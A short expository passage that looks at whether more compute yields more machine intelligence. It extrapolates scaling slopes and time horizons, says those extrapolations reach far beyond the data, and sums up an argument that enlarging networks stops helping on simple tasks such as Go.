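Even within a single machine, room for more computation is not the same as room for more intelligence. If the slope found by Ho and colleagues held, a 10^12-fold increase in effective compute would produce a gain a little over four times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the time horizon kept rising as the 0.45th power of compute, the same increase would lengthen it about 280,000-fold. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond their data, since the models that Whitfill and colleagues compared span only about four orders of magnitude.

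For some tasks, enlarging a network soon stops helping. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that Go has such simple rules that a network stops getting better at predicting the game at a very small size, and that most of a brain-sized network would be wasted on it. Scientific research is much more complicated, so the useful network size should be larger, but nobody can calculate it from the energy needed to erase a bit.
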